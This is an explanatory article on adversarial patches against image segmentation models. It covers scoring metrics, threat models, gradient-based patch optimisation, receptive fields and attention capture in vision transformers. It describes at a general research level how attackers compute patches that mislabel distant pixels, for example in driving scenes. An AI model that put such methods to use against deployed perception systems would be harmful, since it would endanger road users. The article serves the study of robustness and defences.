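# Adversarial patches against image segmentation, and whether self-attention makes them more damaging

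## Segmentation models, adversarial patches and self-attention

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as road, pedestrian or sky, to every pixel of an image. It is used in autonomous driving, medical imaging and remote sensing. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker can set freely to cause wrong predictions. It can be a block of digital pixels or a printed sticker in front of the camera. In segmentation, a patch can also change the predicted class of pixels it doesn't cover. Several research groups attribute much of this effect to self-attention, the operation in transformer networks that lets every part of an image draw on every other part. They expect networks built from convolution, an older and more local operation, to be more robust.

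### Scoring a label map

A segmentation model takes an image of H by W pixels and assigns each pixel a class from a fixed list. The list depends on the dataset. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has 19 classes, and ADE20K, which mixes indoor and outdoor scenes, has 150.

The obvious score is pixel accuracy, the percentage of pixels with the right label. It breaks down when one class fills most of the picture. A survey of the field, *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023), gives the standard case: if over 90% of the pixels belong to class A, a model that answers "A" everywhere scores over 90% and is useless for finding B. The usual remedy is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, count the pixels that carry the label in both the prediction and the reference map, divide by the number that carry it in at least one of the two, and average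 the results over all classes. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, give the formula in pixel counts; in terms of sets it reads

$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c=1}^{N} \frac{|P_c \cap R_c|}{|P_c \cup R_c|}$$

where N is the length of the class list, $P_c$ is the set of pixels that the model labels c, $R_c$ is the set that carries label c in the reference map, and the bars count the pixels in a set.

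Take an image of 100 pixels, 92 of them road and 8 of them pedestrian, and three possible predictions:

| Prediction | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is road | 92% | 0.92 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 6 of the 8 pedestrian pixels right, 4 road pixels wrongly "pedestrian" | 94% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| As above, but with an adversarial patch over 4 more road pixels, which the model labels "pedestrian" | 90% | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

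The first model misses the pedestrian entirely and the second finds most of the figure, yet they differ by only two points in pixel accuracy, compared with 26 in mIoU. The two metrics also differ widely for real models. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, report 82.33% pixel accuracy and 47.56% mIoU for one model on clean ADE20K images. The survey's claim that mIoU is free of the imbalance problem is slightly too strong, though. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, note that mIoU over a whole dataset still favours large objects, since a nearby car contributes far more pixels to its class than a distant one.

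In the third row, mIoU drops by eight points even though no label outside the patch changes, because four false pedestrian pixels are a lot compared with eight real ones. A fall in mIoU alone therefore doesn't establish a remote effect, meaning a change of predicted label at pixels outside the adversarial patch and away from it. For some results, Yuan and colleagues use a pixel accuracy that excludes the patch's own pixels. In the example, that score is 93.75% both with and without the patch, as it should be when no label outside the patch changes.

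### What the attacker may do

A threat model sets out what an attacker can change and what the attacker knows. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels inside one small region in any way, but cannot change anything outside it. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, write A(x, p, l) for the image x with patch p pasted in at location l. The patch need not be faint or resemble what it covers, but its colour values must be valid, which on the usual scale means between 0 and 1.

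Patch size and position vary so much between papers that their results can rarely be compared directly. Yatsura and colleagues put a patch covering 1% of the image on the rear window of a car. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) places a 200-by-200-pixel patch at the centre of 1024-by-2048 Cityscapes images, covering 1.9% of the area. Yuan and colleagues mostly use a 150-by-150-pixel square in the lower right corner.

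The older kind of attack spreads faint noise over the whole image. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical limit, which lets the noise shift any colour value in the image by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range. In its tests, a standard 20-step attack of this kind cut the mIoU of DeepLabV3, a convolutional model, from 76.23% to 5.50% on the PASCAL VOC dataset. Such an attack is hard to use against a real car, because the attacker would have to control every pixel the camera records, and Shekhar and colleagues note that noise computed for one image does not carry over to pictures from other angles or in other light. A patch covers only a percent or two of the pixels, but the attacker can change those pixels by any amount.

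A patch can change the labels of distant pixels only if the network's layers carry its influence across the image, whereas whole-image noise alters every pixel directly and doesn't need to spread. The choice between attention and convolution could therefore matter more for patches than for noise.

A white-box attacker computes the patch with full access to the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that access and must either query the model or build the patch on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defending image classifiers, classes the first two patch attacks as white-box and cites a later one that used reinforcement learning to find patches in the black-box setting.

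Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong labels, while a targeted attack tries to make the model output a full label map chosen in advance. Yuan and colleagues use two such maps. Permute replaces every class in the scene with one that does not appear there, so all the road might become "bed" while keeping its outline. Strip disregards the scene's layout and consists of bands of randomly chosen absent classes. They argue that a Permute result is harder to spot by eye than the result of an untargeted attack, because the shapes still look right. The score for both is target mIoU, the mIoU between the attacked prediction and the target map. Unlike ordinary mIoU, it is higher when the attack is more successful.

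Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), where they attacked image classifiers, models that give one label to a whole picture. The classifier VGG16 labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but when they placed a printed sticker beside it, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Their patch was universal, meaning that it was optimised to work on many images. They had full access to most of the networks they attacked, but they also tested a patch trained on four networks against a fifth that was not used in training.

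Their explanation was that a classifier must pick out the most salient item in the image, and the sticker was more salient than any real object. They therefore predicted that a segmentation model would label a toaster patch "toaster" and that the patch would "not affect other portions of the image". That turned out to be wrong. In a street scene from Shekhar and colleagues, a patch in the middle of the road makes PIDNet-L label road pixels outside the patch as classes such as fence or sidewalk. PIDNet-L is a convolutional model, so attention cannot be the only way a patch's effect spreads beyond the pixels it covers.

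### How an attacker finds the patch

A segmentation model is a chain of differentiable operations, so an attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient, which lists how the model's error would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. To search for a patch, the attacker fills the patch region with starting colours, runs the model, and computes a loss, a single number for how wrong the labels are. The attacker then takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, discards the gradient values outside the patch region, and moves the patch pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss. After clipping the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, the attacker runs the model again with the updated patch and repeats these steps.

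The usual name for this is projected gradient descent. The clipping is the projection, since it puts the patch back among the valid colours. (The attacker who wants errors is really climbing the loss, but the name has stuck.) Shekhar and colleagues write their update as

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)$$

with δ the patch pixels and ε = 0.005, so a pixel needs 200 steps to go from black to white. They average the loss over only those pixels that the model still labels correctly, which keeps the search from spending effort on pixels it has already flipped. Yuan and colleagues run 400 steps per attack and Yatsura and colleagues 1,000. For a targeted attack the loop stays the same and the objective changes: the steps now raise the probability of the attacker's chosen labels. For a universal patch the loss averages over many images, and Brown and colleagues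 also averaged over random positions, sizes and rotations.

This loop finds a damaging patch, but not necessarily the most damaging one. If the gradients are uninformative or the search stops too early, the model will seem more robust than it is. The search may also work better on one architecture than on another.

### Convolution and self-attention

A convolution computes the output at each position as a weighted sum of the inputs in a small square around it, with the same weights everywhere in the image. Inputs farther away can influence that position only through several such layers, each of which carries information a short distance.

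A vision transformer, which uses self-attention, first cuts the image into small squares, 16 by 16 pixels in the example that *STRAP-ViT* (2026) gives. It flattens each square and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce a vector, then adds a code for the square's position. The resulting vector is called a token. With squares of that size, an image of 512 by 512 pixels yields 1,024 tokens.

From every token an attention layer computes three further vectors. The query and the key serve to decide how much one token draws on another, and the value is what the other token then receives. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and with d the length of a query or key, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer for machine translation, define the operation as

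$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

In an example with three tokens and d = 4, √d is 2. The first token is updated using its query, (2, 0, 2, 0), and the three tokens' keys, (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding the products gives 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their sum, 11.11. This gives attention weights, which always sum to 1, of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

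Suppose the first two tokens have the value (1, 0), which might stand for "looks like road", and the third has the value (0, 1), for "looks like sky". The weighted sum for the first token is then (0.91, 0.09), which is mostly "road".

If the third key changes to (2, 0, 2, 0) and every other number stays the same, its score rises from 0 to 4, its exponential rises from 1 to 54.6, and the weights become 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. The first token now receives (0.16, 0.84), which is mostly sky, although the first token itself has not changed. Because the softmax is exponential, a moderate rise in one score takes weight away from all the others. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d to keep long vectors from producing scores so large that the softmax saturates, but the division does not cap any single weight.

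The formula also contains no term for distance. Position enters only through the code added to each token at the start, so the third token could be the neighbouring square or one in the opposite corner. Vaswani and colleagues note that one self-attention layer connects all positions, whereas ordinary convolutions of width k need a stack of roughly n/k layers to link positions n apart. Attention across all positions is called global self-attention. Windowed attention, used in the popular Swin model, needs less computation because each token draws only on tokens in the same window.

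A transformer layer runs several of these operations in parallel, adds the result to each token's old vector, and then passes each token separately through a small network. Attention is therefore the only step in a plain transformer where tokens exchange information.

### Backbone, head and the claim

A segmentation model has two parts. The backbone turns the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors, and the segmentation head turns that grid into class scores at full resolution. Shelhamer and colleagues built an early version from existing classifiers. They replaced the final classifying layer with one that scored 21 classes at each grid position, then interpolated the scores up to individual pixels. Researchers now combine different backbones and heads. Yuan and colleagues test the UPerNet head on both Swin and DeiT, a transformer with global self-attention. They also test Nonlocal, which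 applies global attention to the output of a convolutional backbone. A model described as "CNN-based" (built on a convolutional neural network) can therefore still contain global attention.

Yatsura and colleagues wrote that the output of transformer-based models "may become more vulnerable" if patches manipulate the global self-attention. They illustrated this with an attack on Swin, whose attention is windowed rather than global. *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) makes the claim without hedging, calling vision transformers "significantly more vulnerable to patch-based attacks due to their global attention mechanisms" and citing three earlier works. One of these, by Mahmood and colleagues, is also on Yuan and colleagues' list of studies that found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks in most scenarios, so the citations alone are not enough to support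 the claim.

Stated precisely enough to test, the claim is that a segmentation model with global self-attention mislabels more pixels away from an adversarial patch than a convolutional model of similar accuracy does, when the patches are the same size and are placed and optimised in the same way. The proposed reason is that tokens anywhere in the image can place a large share of their attention weight on the patch within a single layer.

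## How far a patch reaches in a convolutional network

Each output of a convolutional layer depends on a small square of inputs, called its receptive field, so a single layer keeps the effect of an adversarial patch near the patch. Whether a whole segmentation network also has localised receptive fields depends on how many layers it has, how they are spaced, and whether its designers added a module to carry information across the image.

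### The receptive field

The receptive field of an output is the set of all input pixels that can affect it at all. For one 3-by-3 convolution it is 3 pixels across. Put a second such layer on top, and an output draws on three neighbouring values along each axis, each of which draws on three pixels. These overlap, so the field is 5 pixels across. For a stack of L layers the width is

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

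where $k_l$ is the width of the kernel (the square of weights) in layer l and $s_i$ is the stride of layer i, the number of positions that the kernel moves between neighbouring outputs. The product is there because, after a layer with stride 2, neighbouring values stand for places two pixels apart, so whatever later layers add counts double. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) sets out derivations for such calculations. The tutorial site AI Summer gives the rule as a recursion: start from one output and, for each layer on the way down, multiply the width by the stride and add the kernel width minus the stride.

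Ten 3-by-3 convolutional layers with stride 1 have a receptive field 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 pixels wide. In that network, an adversarial patch cannot change any label more than 10 pixels from its edge, whatever the patch contains. But the network would be a poor segmenter, since 21 pixels is about 1% of the width of a Cityscapes image.

Designers can widen the field without adding weights by using stride or dilation. If the second, fourth and sixth of the ten layers have stride 2, the field grows to 93 pixels. Dilation spaces the inputs of a kernel d pixels apart, so the term $k_l - 1$ becomes $d(k_l - 1)$. With dilations of 2, 4 and 8 in the last three layers and stride 1 throughout, the field is 1 + 7 × 2 + 2 × (2 + 4 + 8) = 43 pixels. If the dilation doubles at every layer, from 1 up to 512, the field of ten layers is 2,047 pixels, one less than the width of a Cityscapes image.

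Real networks are deeper than ten layers and use stride, dilation or both. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) notes that the receptive field of ResNet, for years the standard convolutional backbone, is in theory larger than the input image. By the strict definition, then, its receptive fields are not localised.

### The effective receptive field

They are localised in a weaker sense, because some pixels in a receptive field influence the output more than others. In the ten-layer network, only one chain of connections leads to the output from a corner pixel of the 21-by-21 field, compared with about 80 million from the central pixel. If all the weights are equal, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of chains, and the central 11-by-11 square has 94% of the total influence in 27% of the area.

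Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, call the region of pixels with a non-negligible influence on an output the effective receptive field. They measure influence by the partial derivative of the output with respect to each input pixel. To compute it, they set the gradient to 1 at the central output and 0 at all the others, then run backpropagation down to the image. Since the result depends on the image as well as the weights, they mostly work with averages. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) instead uses "effective receptive field" for every pixel that can influence a neuron, which is the full receptive field as defined above.

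Their main theoretical result is that, as layers accumulate, the influence takes the shape of a Gaussian bell curve around the centre. For n layers with equal weights its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

which is 2.6 pixels for ten 3-by-3 layers and 5.2 pixels for forty. The full receptive field grows from 21 to 81 pixels over the same range. Quadrupling the depth therefore roughly quadruples the region that can matter and only doubles the region that does. The proof covers linear networks, and the extension to the usual nonlinear ones needs simplifying assumptions, but the experiments agree with it fairly well: the measured size grew as the 0.56th power of depth, where the theory predicts the square root.

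For trained networks, the best figure comes from a segmentation model that Luo and colleagues trained on CamVid, a dataset of street scenes. The model was a ResNet with 16 residual blocks and four subsampling steps, and its full receptive field was 505 by 505 pixels. The diameter of its effective field grew from about 100 pixels before training to about 150 after it, so training made the network use more distant pixels. If the effective field is round, it covered about 7% of the full field's area after training.

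This gives less protection against an adversarial patch than the 7% suggests. The derivative describes a tiny change to one pixel of an ordinary image, whereas an attacker changes thousands of pixels at once, by up to the full colour range, and chooses every change to push the output in the same direction. If each pixel in a 200-by-200-pixel patch far from the output has a thousandth of the central pixel's influence, the patch's 40,000 pixels, pushed the same way, together have the influence of 40 central pixels. The effective receptive field is therefore a fair guide to where damage should start to fade, but only the full receptive field sets a limit that no attacker can exceed.

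### Convolutional networks with image-wide context

People who build segmentation models regard a small effective field as a defect. Zhao and colleagues show an image in which FCN, the fully convolutional network of Shelhamer and colleagues, labels a boat as a car. The boat's shape is ambiguous, but the river around it makes a car unlikely. PSPNet, the network Zhao and colleagues propose, supplies the missing context by pooling. A dilated ResNet first produces a feature map at one eighth of the image's resolution. PSPNet averages this map over grids of 1 by 1, 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 cells. It reduces the number of channels in each grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the feature map by interpolation, and concatenates the results with the original features before the final classification. Every position therefore receives an average of the entire image. On ADE20K this raised the mIoU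 of a ResNet-50 model from 37.23% to 41.68%.

PSPNet has no queries or keys, so an attacker can't raise the weight of an adversarial patch in the whole-image average. That weight is roughly the patch's share of the area, perhaps 2%. But the attacker can look for a pattern that produces very large feature values under the patch, and a few extreme values can distort a plain average.

*PSANet* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed average with weights that the network computes from the image. Each position on the feature map has a learned attention mask over all the other positions. Each position collects features from the others to improve its own prediction and distributes its own features to help with theirs. This is attention in the broad sense, but it differs from the query-key operation of transformers. *Dual Attention Network for Scene Segmentation* (Fu, Liu and colleagues,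 2018) describes PSANet as obtaining the relations between positions from a convolution layer and their relative location.

The network that Fu and colleagues themselves propose, DANet, does use self-attention proper. It too begins with a dilated ResNet. From the resulting features A, convolution layers compute three new maps, B, C and D, which play the parts of key, query and value. The attention weight that position j gives to position i, and the updated feature at j, are

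$$s_{ji} = \frac{\exp(B_i \cdot C_j)}{\sum_{i} \exp(B_i \cdot C_j)}, \qquad E_j = \alpha \sum_{i} s_{ji} D_i + A_j$$

The sums run over all positions, of which a 512 by 1,024 pixel image has 8,192. The factor α starts at 0, so the network begins training as an ordinary convolutional model and learns how much attention to mix in. A second branch computes similar weights between channels instead of positions. On the Cityscapes validation set, position attention alone raised the mIoU of a ResNet-50 model from 70.03% to 75.74%, and both branches together raised it to 76.34%.

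Fu and colleagues argue that this selectivity can also be protective. They write that with simpler kinds of context, large salient objects such as cars and buildings can spoil the labels of inconspicuous ones, whereas attention lets a position draw mainly on features similar to its own. This is plausible for natural images, but an attacker can try to give an adversarial patch features similar to those that other positions draw on. Still, the argument is a reason not to assume that attention must be worse than pooling.

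PSPNet, PSANet and DANet are CNN-based, but each has a single module near the output that connects every position to every other. The claim that CNNs have localised receptive fields therefore does not apply to them, and any comparison between CNNs and transformers depends heavily on whether the CNN is an FCN or one of these three.

### Perturbing one region to fool another

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested whether this wider context makes a network easier to attack from a distance. Their method keeps two regions strictly apart. The perturbation mask M marks the pixels that the attacker may change. The fooling mask F marks the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change. In an indirect attack the two do not overlap, so every success is a change of label at a pixel that the attacker never touched. For a targeted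 attack they search for the perturbation

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{j : F_j = 1} J\big(y^{t}_j, f(X + M \odot \delta)_j\big) + \sum_{j : F_j = 0} J\big(y^{pred}_j, f(X + M \odot \delta)_j\big)$$

where X is the image, f the network, J the cross-entropy loss and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel. The first sum pulls the pixels in F towards the attacker's labels $y^t$. The second holds all other pixels at the labels $y^{pred}$ that the network gave to the clean image, and it worked: outside the fooling mask, the labels stayed the same more than 98% of the time.

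In the main experiments, the attacker perturbs only static classes, such as road, building and sky, and tries to make traffic disappear from the segmentation by giving every pixel of the dynamic classes, such as cars and people, the label of the nearest static region. The test set was 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles fill more than 8% of the picture, at a resolution of 512 by 1,024. The search ran for at most 100 steps and stopped once it had fooled 90% of the targeted pixels, so 90% is the highest success rate to expect in these results.

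FCN, PSPNet and PSANet are closely comparable because all three use a ResNet-50 backbone, and PSANet's developers had trained this FCN together with PSANet through an auxiliary loss. DANet is less well matched. According to the main text, it shares the same ResNet backbone, but the supplement lists the deeper ResNet-101. The study also included DRN, a smaller residual network that relies on dilation. Results for U-Net, a convolutional encoder-decoder that shrinks the feature map and then enlarges it, appear in the supplement. Nakka and Salzmann had to train the U-Net themselves and reached a clean mIoU of only 33.7%.

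When the attacker could use the whole static region but change each colour value by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack fooled 29% of the targeted pixels in FCN, 56% in DRN, 79% in DANet, and 85% in both PSPNet and PSANet. That already separates the models, but many of the perturbed pixels lay right next to the cars. The more telling experiment imposed a minimum distance between the perturbed pixels and any dynamic object, and allowed much larger changes, up to half the colour range:

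| Model | How distant features reach a position | Clean mIoU | 0 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Stacked convolution | 0.66 | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Dilated convolution | 0.64 | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| PSPNet | Pyramid pooling | 0.73 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Learned attention masks | 0.72 | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| DANet | Self-attention | 0.67 | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
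| U-Net | Shrinking and enlarging the map | 0.34 | 89% | 70% | 60% | 47% |

The percentages are the share of targeted pixels that took the attacker's label. FCN is easy to fool when the patch is right next to the targeted pixels, but almost immune when it is 50 pixels away. This fits the work on effective receptive fields, in which a pixel's influence can in principle reach much farther but fades quickly with distance. Dilation extends the range somewhat. At 100 pixels, the attack fails completely on FCN, but the three models with image-wide modules remain vulnerable.

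Pooling alone is enough to produce the effect. PSPNet has no attention of any kind, yet at 100 pixels it lost 60% of the targeted pixels, more than DANet did. At 150 pixels DANet, the only model here with the query-key operation, was the least affected of the three context models. (These are the results for a limit on the change to each colour value. With a limit on the total size of the perturbation, the main text and the supplement disagree about PSPNet, giving 23% and 56% at 100 pixels, so that version is harder to use.)

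In Nakka and Salzmann's results, a network's vulnerability to distant patches tracks how information travels through it better than it tracks accuracy, although they conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive. DANet was hardly more accurate than FCN on clean images, and DRN was slightly less accurate, but both were easier to attack than FCN. U-Net was by far the least accurate and about as vulnerable as PSANet, but this is weak evidence because poorly trained models may be fragile for other reasons.

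### Smaller regions and a fixed patch

To make the attack more like a sticker than a perturbation spread over all the distant road and buildings, Nakka and Salzmann ran a version that looks for the best small places to attack. They divided the static region into blocks of 60 by 120 pixels, added a penalty that drives the perturbation in most blocks to zero, kept the blocks with the strongest perturbation, and optimised again on those alone. When the attacker could perturb only 5% of the static region, the success rate was 1% for FCN, 4.5% for DRN, 21% for both PSPNet and DANet, and 44% for PSANet.

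They repeated this on 250 images from Pascal VOC, perturbing the background to erase the foreground objects. At the same 5%, the attack succeeded on 13% of targeted pixels in FCN and 68% in PSANet. These figures come from the supplement, since the main text repeats the Cityscapes rows under the Pascal VOC heading. For PSANet, the success rate was 80% with a tenth of the background available but 68% with a quarter. An attacker with more pixels should do at least as well, which suggests that the search did not always find the strongest attack.

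The closest they came to an adversarial patch in the present sense was a universal one: a single rectangle at the centre of the image, optimised on 100 Cityscapes images and tested on the other 400. It changed each colour value by at most 0.3, so the original picture remained partly visible beneath it. The goal was untargeted and covered the whole image. The table gives the share of all pixels whose label changed, by the size of the rectangle:

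| Model | 1.0% of the image | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| DRN | 3% | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| DANet | 4% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 3% | 11% | 27% | 83% |
| U-Net | 26% | 58% | 76% | 90% |
| PSANet | 37% | 60% | 70% | 90% |

These scores include the pixels under the rectangle, so the figures for FCN amount to the patch and a border around it. PSPNet behaves almost like FCN when the patch is small and collapses when the patch covers 9% of the image. A fixed average would produce roughly this result, because the patch gains weight in it only by gaining area. PSANet lost 37% of its labels to a patch covering 1% of the image. PSPNet and PSANet have the same backbone and nearly the same clean accuracy, and both can carry information across the whole image, so their difference must come largely from how they carry it. PSANet's masks depend on the image,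 and a patch can influence them. But DANet's attention weights also depend on the image, and DANet did worse than PSPNet only at the smallest patch size, by one point.

There is also some direct evidence of where in the network the damage enters. In the top four layers of PSPNet and PSANet, Nakka and Salzmann compared the features at each position with the typical features of each class and marked the nearest class. In attacked images, the nearest class moved towards the attacker's label in the final layers, and the assignments were completely wrong in the context module of both networks. They showed this only in example images, with no count across the dataset, but the failure appears where the context hypothesis predicts.

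### Remote patches without a limit on colour

Mirsky (2021), in *IPatch*, aimed to build what he called a remote adversarial patch, which makes a model predict a chosen class at a chosen place elsewhere in the image. His explanation also relies on context. Nearby water raises a model's confidence that an object is a boat, and a patch can imitate such cues. In one demonstration, a patch made a street-scene model label a conference-logo-shaped area on a slice of bread as a tree.

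The experiments used CamVid images of 360 by 480 pixels and 37 models, each combining one of eight convolutional encoders with one of five segmentation architectures. Mirsky counted an attack as successful if the model assigned the chosen class to at least 80% of the target region. When each patch was computed for a single image and the target was at the centre, the smallest patches that worked were about 60 to 75 pixels wide, covering 2% to 3% of the image. At 100 pixels, nearly all attacks succeeded. On the four easiest classes, the average success rate was up to 93%, depending on the model.

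The patch's effect depended on the scene. Extending an existing region, for instance by making a car look larger, was easier than creating an isolated one, such as a tree in the middle of the road. On a blank image, the patch could not change remote labels in the segmentation models at all. Both observations fit the idea that the patch works by exploiting correlations the model has learned between parts of a scene.

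Mirsky obtained the 93% without clipping the pixel values, a large qualification that appears in the abstract of the published version of *IPatch* (2023) but not in the 2021 abstract. The optimiser could choose colours far outside the range that an image file can store or a camera can record, and with inputs of unlimited size even a very weak connection can carry a strong signal. The experiment therefore shows that paths exist from the patch to distant labels in these convolutional networks, but not how much a real patch could influence those labels. Mirsky leaves patches with clipping to future work.

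His ranking of architectures doesn't fit a simple version of the context hypothesis well. FPN and Unet++, which combine feature maps from several scales, were the most susceptible, and PSPNet, which averages over the entire image, was the least. Mirsky attributes the vulnerability of FPN and Unet++ to skip connections, which let features bypass parts of the network and, in his view, help it capture global context. Yet Luo and colleagues found that skip connections make the effective receptive field smaller, so reach may not be the whole explanation. The ranking is also based on only ten images and four classes per model, with three minutes of optimisation for each image, and the order might differ if the patches were clipped to valid values. Still, both Mirsky and Nakka and Salzmann found a member of the U-Net family among the easiest models to attack (Unet++ and U-Net respectively), and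 neither study's explanation for this involves self-attention.

The 2021 workshop paper *Delving into the Remote Adversarial Patch in Semantic Segmentation* attributes the new risk from remote patches to larger receptive fields, which both dilated convolution and attention produce. Its attacks on models with receptive fields of different sizes lowered mIoU by 30% to 100%. In physical-world experiments, a patch printed on the road made the model miss a vehicle at several positions that the attacker did not know in advance.

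### Context as the rival explanation

Together, these works support the view that long-range context, rather than self-attention in particular, makes a segmentation model vulnerable to distant patches. If a model uses distant pixels to decide a label, an attacker who controls those pixels has some control over the label. A model can get this context from self-attention, but also from pooling, dilation and repeated downsampling of the feature map.

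Both explanations predict the result of the most common comparison, that a transformer with global self-attention should be more vulnerable than an FCN, since the transformer has both attention and a longer reach. Their predictions differ only when reach is held roughly constant. The context hypothesis then predicts that a convolutional model with image-wide pooling should be about as vulnerable as one with attention, while the attention hypothesis predicts that it should be clearly safer.

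The early evidence on this test is divided. The similar results for PSPNet and DANet at moderate distances and the collapse of PSPNet under a large patch both favour the context hypothesis. The gap between PSPNet and PSANet under a small patch counts against it, because the model with learned weights did far worse than the model with fixed ones. A reasonable reading is that the effect requires long-range context and that the way a model weighs distant features can make the effect much larger. Yuan and colleagues later attacked both convolutional and transformer backbones with patches, and attributed the damage to the attention mechanism in both.

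These results are also old for this field. Neither Nakka and Salzmann nor Mirsky tested a vision transformer, and one of the attacks was weaker than later ones, while the other was less realistic. PSANet and DANet apply attention near the output, to features that a convolutional backbone has already computed, whereas a plain vision transformer applies it in every layer. A patch can therefore alter the features of distant tokens in early layers, and those altered features affect the queries and keys in every later layer.

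## How a patch draws attention to itself in a vision transformer

In a vision transformer, unlike in PSPNet's fixed average, the pattern of an adversarial patch affects how much weight the patch receives, because its pixels determine the keys of the tokens it covers. With the right pattern, an attacker can concentrate most of the attention weight of queries from all over the image on those few tokens, a state called attention capture. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) worked out when this can occur and designed an attack to cause it. They tested image classifiers and an object detector, and other researchers have since used similar losses to attack segmentation models.

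### How far ahead a key must be

An image of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 tokens. If a query has the same score with every key, each token gets 1/1,024 of its attention weight, or about 0.1%. Now let the patch cover one token, and let that token's key score higher than all the others by Δ. Its attention weight is then

$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + 1023}$$

| Lead in score (Δ) | Attention weight on the patch |
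|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 12.7% |
| 6.93 | 50% |
| 9 | 88.8% |
| 11.53 | 99% |

A lead of 3 achieves almost nothing. Between 5 and 9, the patch goes from an eighth of the weight to nearly nine tenths.

Having more tokens hardly protects the model. The patch's key needs a score lead of 5.27 to take half the attention weight among the 196 tokens of a 224-by-224 image, and 9.01 among the 8,192 positions of the DANet example. A plain average would give a single position 42 times less weight in the second case, but under the softmax the attacker can make up the difference with 3.7 more points of score. A strong competing key doesn't help much either. If an ordinary key already holds half the weight among the 1,024, the patch's key needs a lead of 7.62 over the rest, instead of 6.93, to take half.

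Leads of this size are possible. If queries and keys have d = 64 entries and the query's entries are all about 1 in size, then moving every entry of the key by 1 in the query's direction adds 64/√64 = 8 points to the score. But to capture attention, one key must score highly with hundreds of different queries at once, and moving it towards one query may lower its score with another.

### When one key can attract every query

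Lovisotto and colleagues studied this difficulty in a small experiment without a trained network. They drew each token at random, with d entries of mean μ and variance 1. A token's query was the token multiplied by −w, and its key was the token multiplied by w. The attacker could change only one token, by at most ε in each entry. The attack succeeded if at least 95% of the queries had at least 99% of their attention weight on that token.

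Because of the minus sign, the queries lie on the opposite side of zero from the keys. The attacker therefore lowers every entry of the token by ε, which moves its key towards the queries. For the query that comes from a token x, the score with the altered key rises by

$$\frac{w^2 \varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k \;\approx\; w^2\, \varepsilon\, \mu \sqrt{d}$$

The gain grows with the size of the projection weights (w), the dimension (d) and the distance of the inputs from zero (μ), so increasing any of them makes capture easier. When Lovisotto and colleagues varied d from 4 to 128 and μ from 0.5 to 5, the smallest ε that worked fell as w, d or μ rose. With w = 1, each unit of ε adds about 1 point to the score when d is 4 and μ is 0.5, and about 57 points when d is 128 and μ is 5.

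When the inputs are off-centre, a single change to a token can raise its score with almost all the queries at once. The queries form one cluster and the keys another, each with spread w, and the centres are 2wμ apart in every entry. All the queries therefore lie in roughly the same direction from any key. If μ is 0.5 and d is 64, lowering the token's entries raises its score with more than 99.9% of the queries. If μ is 0, the clusters coincide, and the same change raises the score with half of the queries and lowers it with the other half.

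Larger projection weights make the softmax sharper, but they don't make the clusters more distinct, because they increase the distance between clusters and the spread within them by the same factor. All differences between scores grow with w², so at large w the key with the highest score takes nearly all the weight, and the patch's key only has to score slightly higher than the others.

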